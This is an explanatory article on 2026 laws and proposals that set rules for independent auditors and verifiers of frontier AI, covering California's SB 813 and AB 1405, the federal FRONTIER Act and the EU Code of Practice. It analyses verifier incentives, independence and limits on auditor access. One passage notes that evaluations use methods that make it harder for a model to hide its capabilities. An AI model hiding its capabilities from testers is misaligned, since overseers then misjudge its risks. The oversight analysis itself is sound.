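California's governor approved two laws on 9 September 2026. Neither makes a developer submit to an audit. They regulate the people who offer one.

SB 813 requires a state agency to decide, by the start of 2028, how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether applicants can assess the risks an AI system poses and reach conclusions free from the assessed company's control. Verifiers may charge the companies they assess market rates. Each year, a verifier must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence, but the law does not require it to publish its findings about a model.

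The law gives developers a small reason to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined it under a standard the state has identified is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. Because the wording refers to the fact of the audit and not its result, a company that wants this advantage has no reason to look for the strictest verifier.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of compliance with state law. The final text does not contain the advanced standard.

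AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from assessing their own work or having any relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though ordinary audit fees are allowed. They also cannot assign anyone to an audit who, in the past 12 months, had material responsibility for its subject as an employee of the same company.

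The rule on future jobs is weaker. Individual auditors may not seek or accept work at the company while they are auditing it, but they may do so as soon as the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months. Greenblatt's proposed contract is stricter than either version because it rules out pay from any AI company for five years.

AB 1405 requires the audit report to state its limitations, including what the auditor did not assess and material gaps in the evidence or access. Any argument that an AI system is unsafe could use the same rule. This disclosure would stop a company from presenting a check of three documents as a check of everything. However, the report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

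The register should not hinder independent critics, because the law defines an auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, and it covers only compliance audits. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case would probably not have needed to register.

### A federal bill on whether the precautions are adequate

The FRONTIER Act, the bill that comes closest to requiring an unsafety argument, is not yet law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Jay Obernolte, who introduced it, hoped in September for a November hearing and thought Congress could combine it with other AI bills in time for a December vote. The office of his co-sponsor Lori Trahan says the bill would federalise the frontier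 safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Illinois audit could therefore disappear before anyone has carried one out.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes an annual compliance audit, for which the developer again chooses the auditor and may pay. It adds a second check for "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Federally licensed organisations would judge whether these developers' frameworks, governance, monitoring and precautions are adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, draws the same distinction between verifiers, who ask whether a framework would reduce catastrophic risk if followed, and auditors, who certify that the company followed it.

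The bill counts precautions as adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This test could be permissive. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster that kills thousands of people and costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million a year, and a popular model's benefits could easily exceed that. The same model would miss the target in the example safety case by Buhl and colleagues, which is less than one in ten million. Under the bill, critics would have to argue about the benefits as well as the danger.

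The licensing rules are more promising. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the whole AI industry, not just of the company they assess, and disclose their sources of funding. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to act on.

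Unlike the state laws, this gives a verifier a selfish reason to look for flaws. The incentive resembles the one that repeat checks gave auditors in Gujarat, who knew that someone might catch a false reading. But it depends on someone discovering the verifier's mistake. A model with inadequate safeguards could run for years without a disaster, and the verifier that approved it would keep its licence. Verifiers might also protect themselves by listing every problem they can imagine, which would bury the serious ones.

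### The EU Code of Practice

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for large-scale dangers, in addition to the company's own tests. The tests should use methods that make it harder for a model to hide what it can do. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission. This helps a team arguing that a model is unsafe, because a company that could watch the tests would know which objections to prepare for.

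A developer does not need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one it has already assessed. It is also exempt if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few teams are qualified, developers may find this second exception easy to use.

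The evaluators' reports go to the AI Office along with the developer's own, as far as confidentiality permits. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, and Meta refused to in 2025. The AI Office has the power to examine a model whether or not its developer has signed.

### The security objection

Developers have a strong argument against giving outsiders deep access. Anyone who can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) can run it without the company's safeguards, and each person given access is another target for thieves. Thieves have already stolen an access key from METR, an evaluator.

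Illinois deals with the problem by letting the developer control how an auditor reads its material. If the auditor needs the unredacted results of a weapons test, for example, the company can make the auditor read them at its own office, forbid notes and copies, and require a confidentiality agreement. Those safeguards suit a 50-page report but would work badly for the records of the Hugging Face attack, which the investigators could get through only with the help of AI agents. To review records like those, an auditor would need to run software and keep working notes on the developer's computers. Illinois permits this but does not require it.

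These restrictions can also protect a company from criticism. An auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to defend a finding that the developer later disputes. The Act allows security protocols for specific purposes, such as protecting trade secrets and public safety, but it does not specify who decides whether a restriction is excessive.

### Where evaluators want more than the rules provide

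Neither the state laws nor the Code contains anything like Apollo Research's parity rule, which would give outside testers the same access as internal ones. Illinois ties access to what a compliance audit requires, and California leaves it to the contract. Developers have mostly preferred to negotiate access case by case, as OpenAI did with its four assessors.

Commercial ties are another point of disagreement. In their open letter, evaluators objected to the kind of tie Anthropic has with Accenture through their joint business group. The Illinois ban on a "financial interest" might not cover that group, because the Act does not define the term and a partnership is different from owning shares. California's AB 1405 explicitly mentions business relationships, so it is closer to what the evaluators asked for. It would still apply only if Accenture were auditing compliance with state law, and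 Accenture's work for Anthropic is mainly about how the models behave.

These laws, the EU Code and the federal bill's rules for licensing verifiers do not require anyone to write the best available argument that a model is unsafe. The Code calls for the developer to describe foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. That description gives a critic a useful start, but the developer writes it. The FRONTIER Act would reward a verifier for finding a serious flaw but would still let the verifier begin by asking whether the developer's precautions are good enough.
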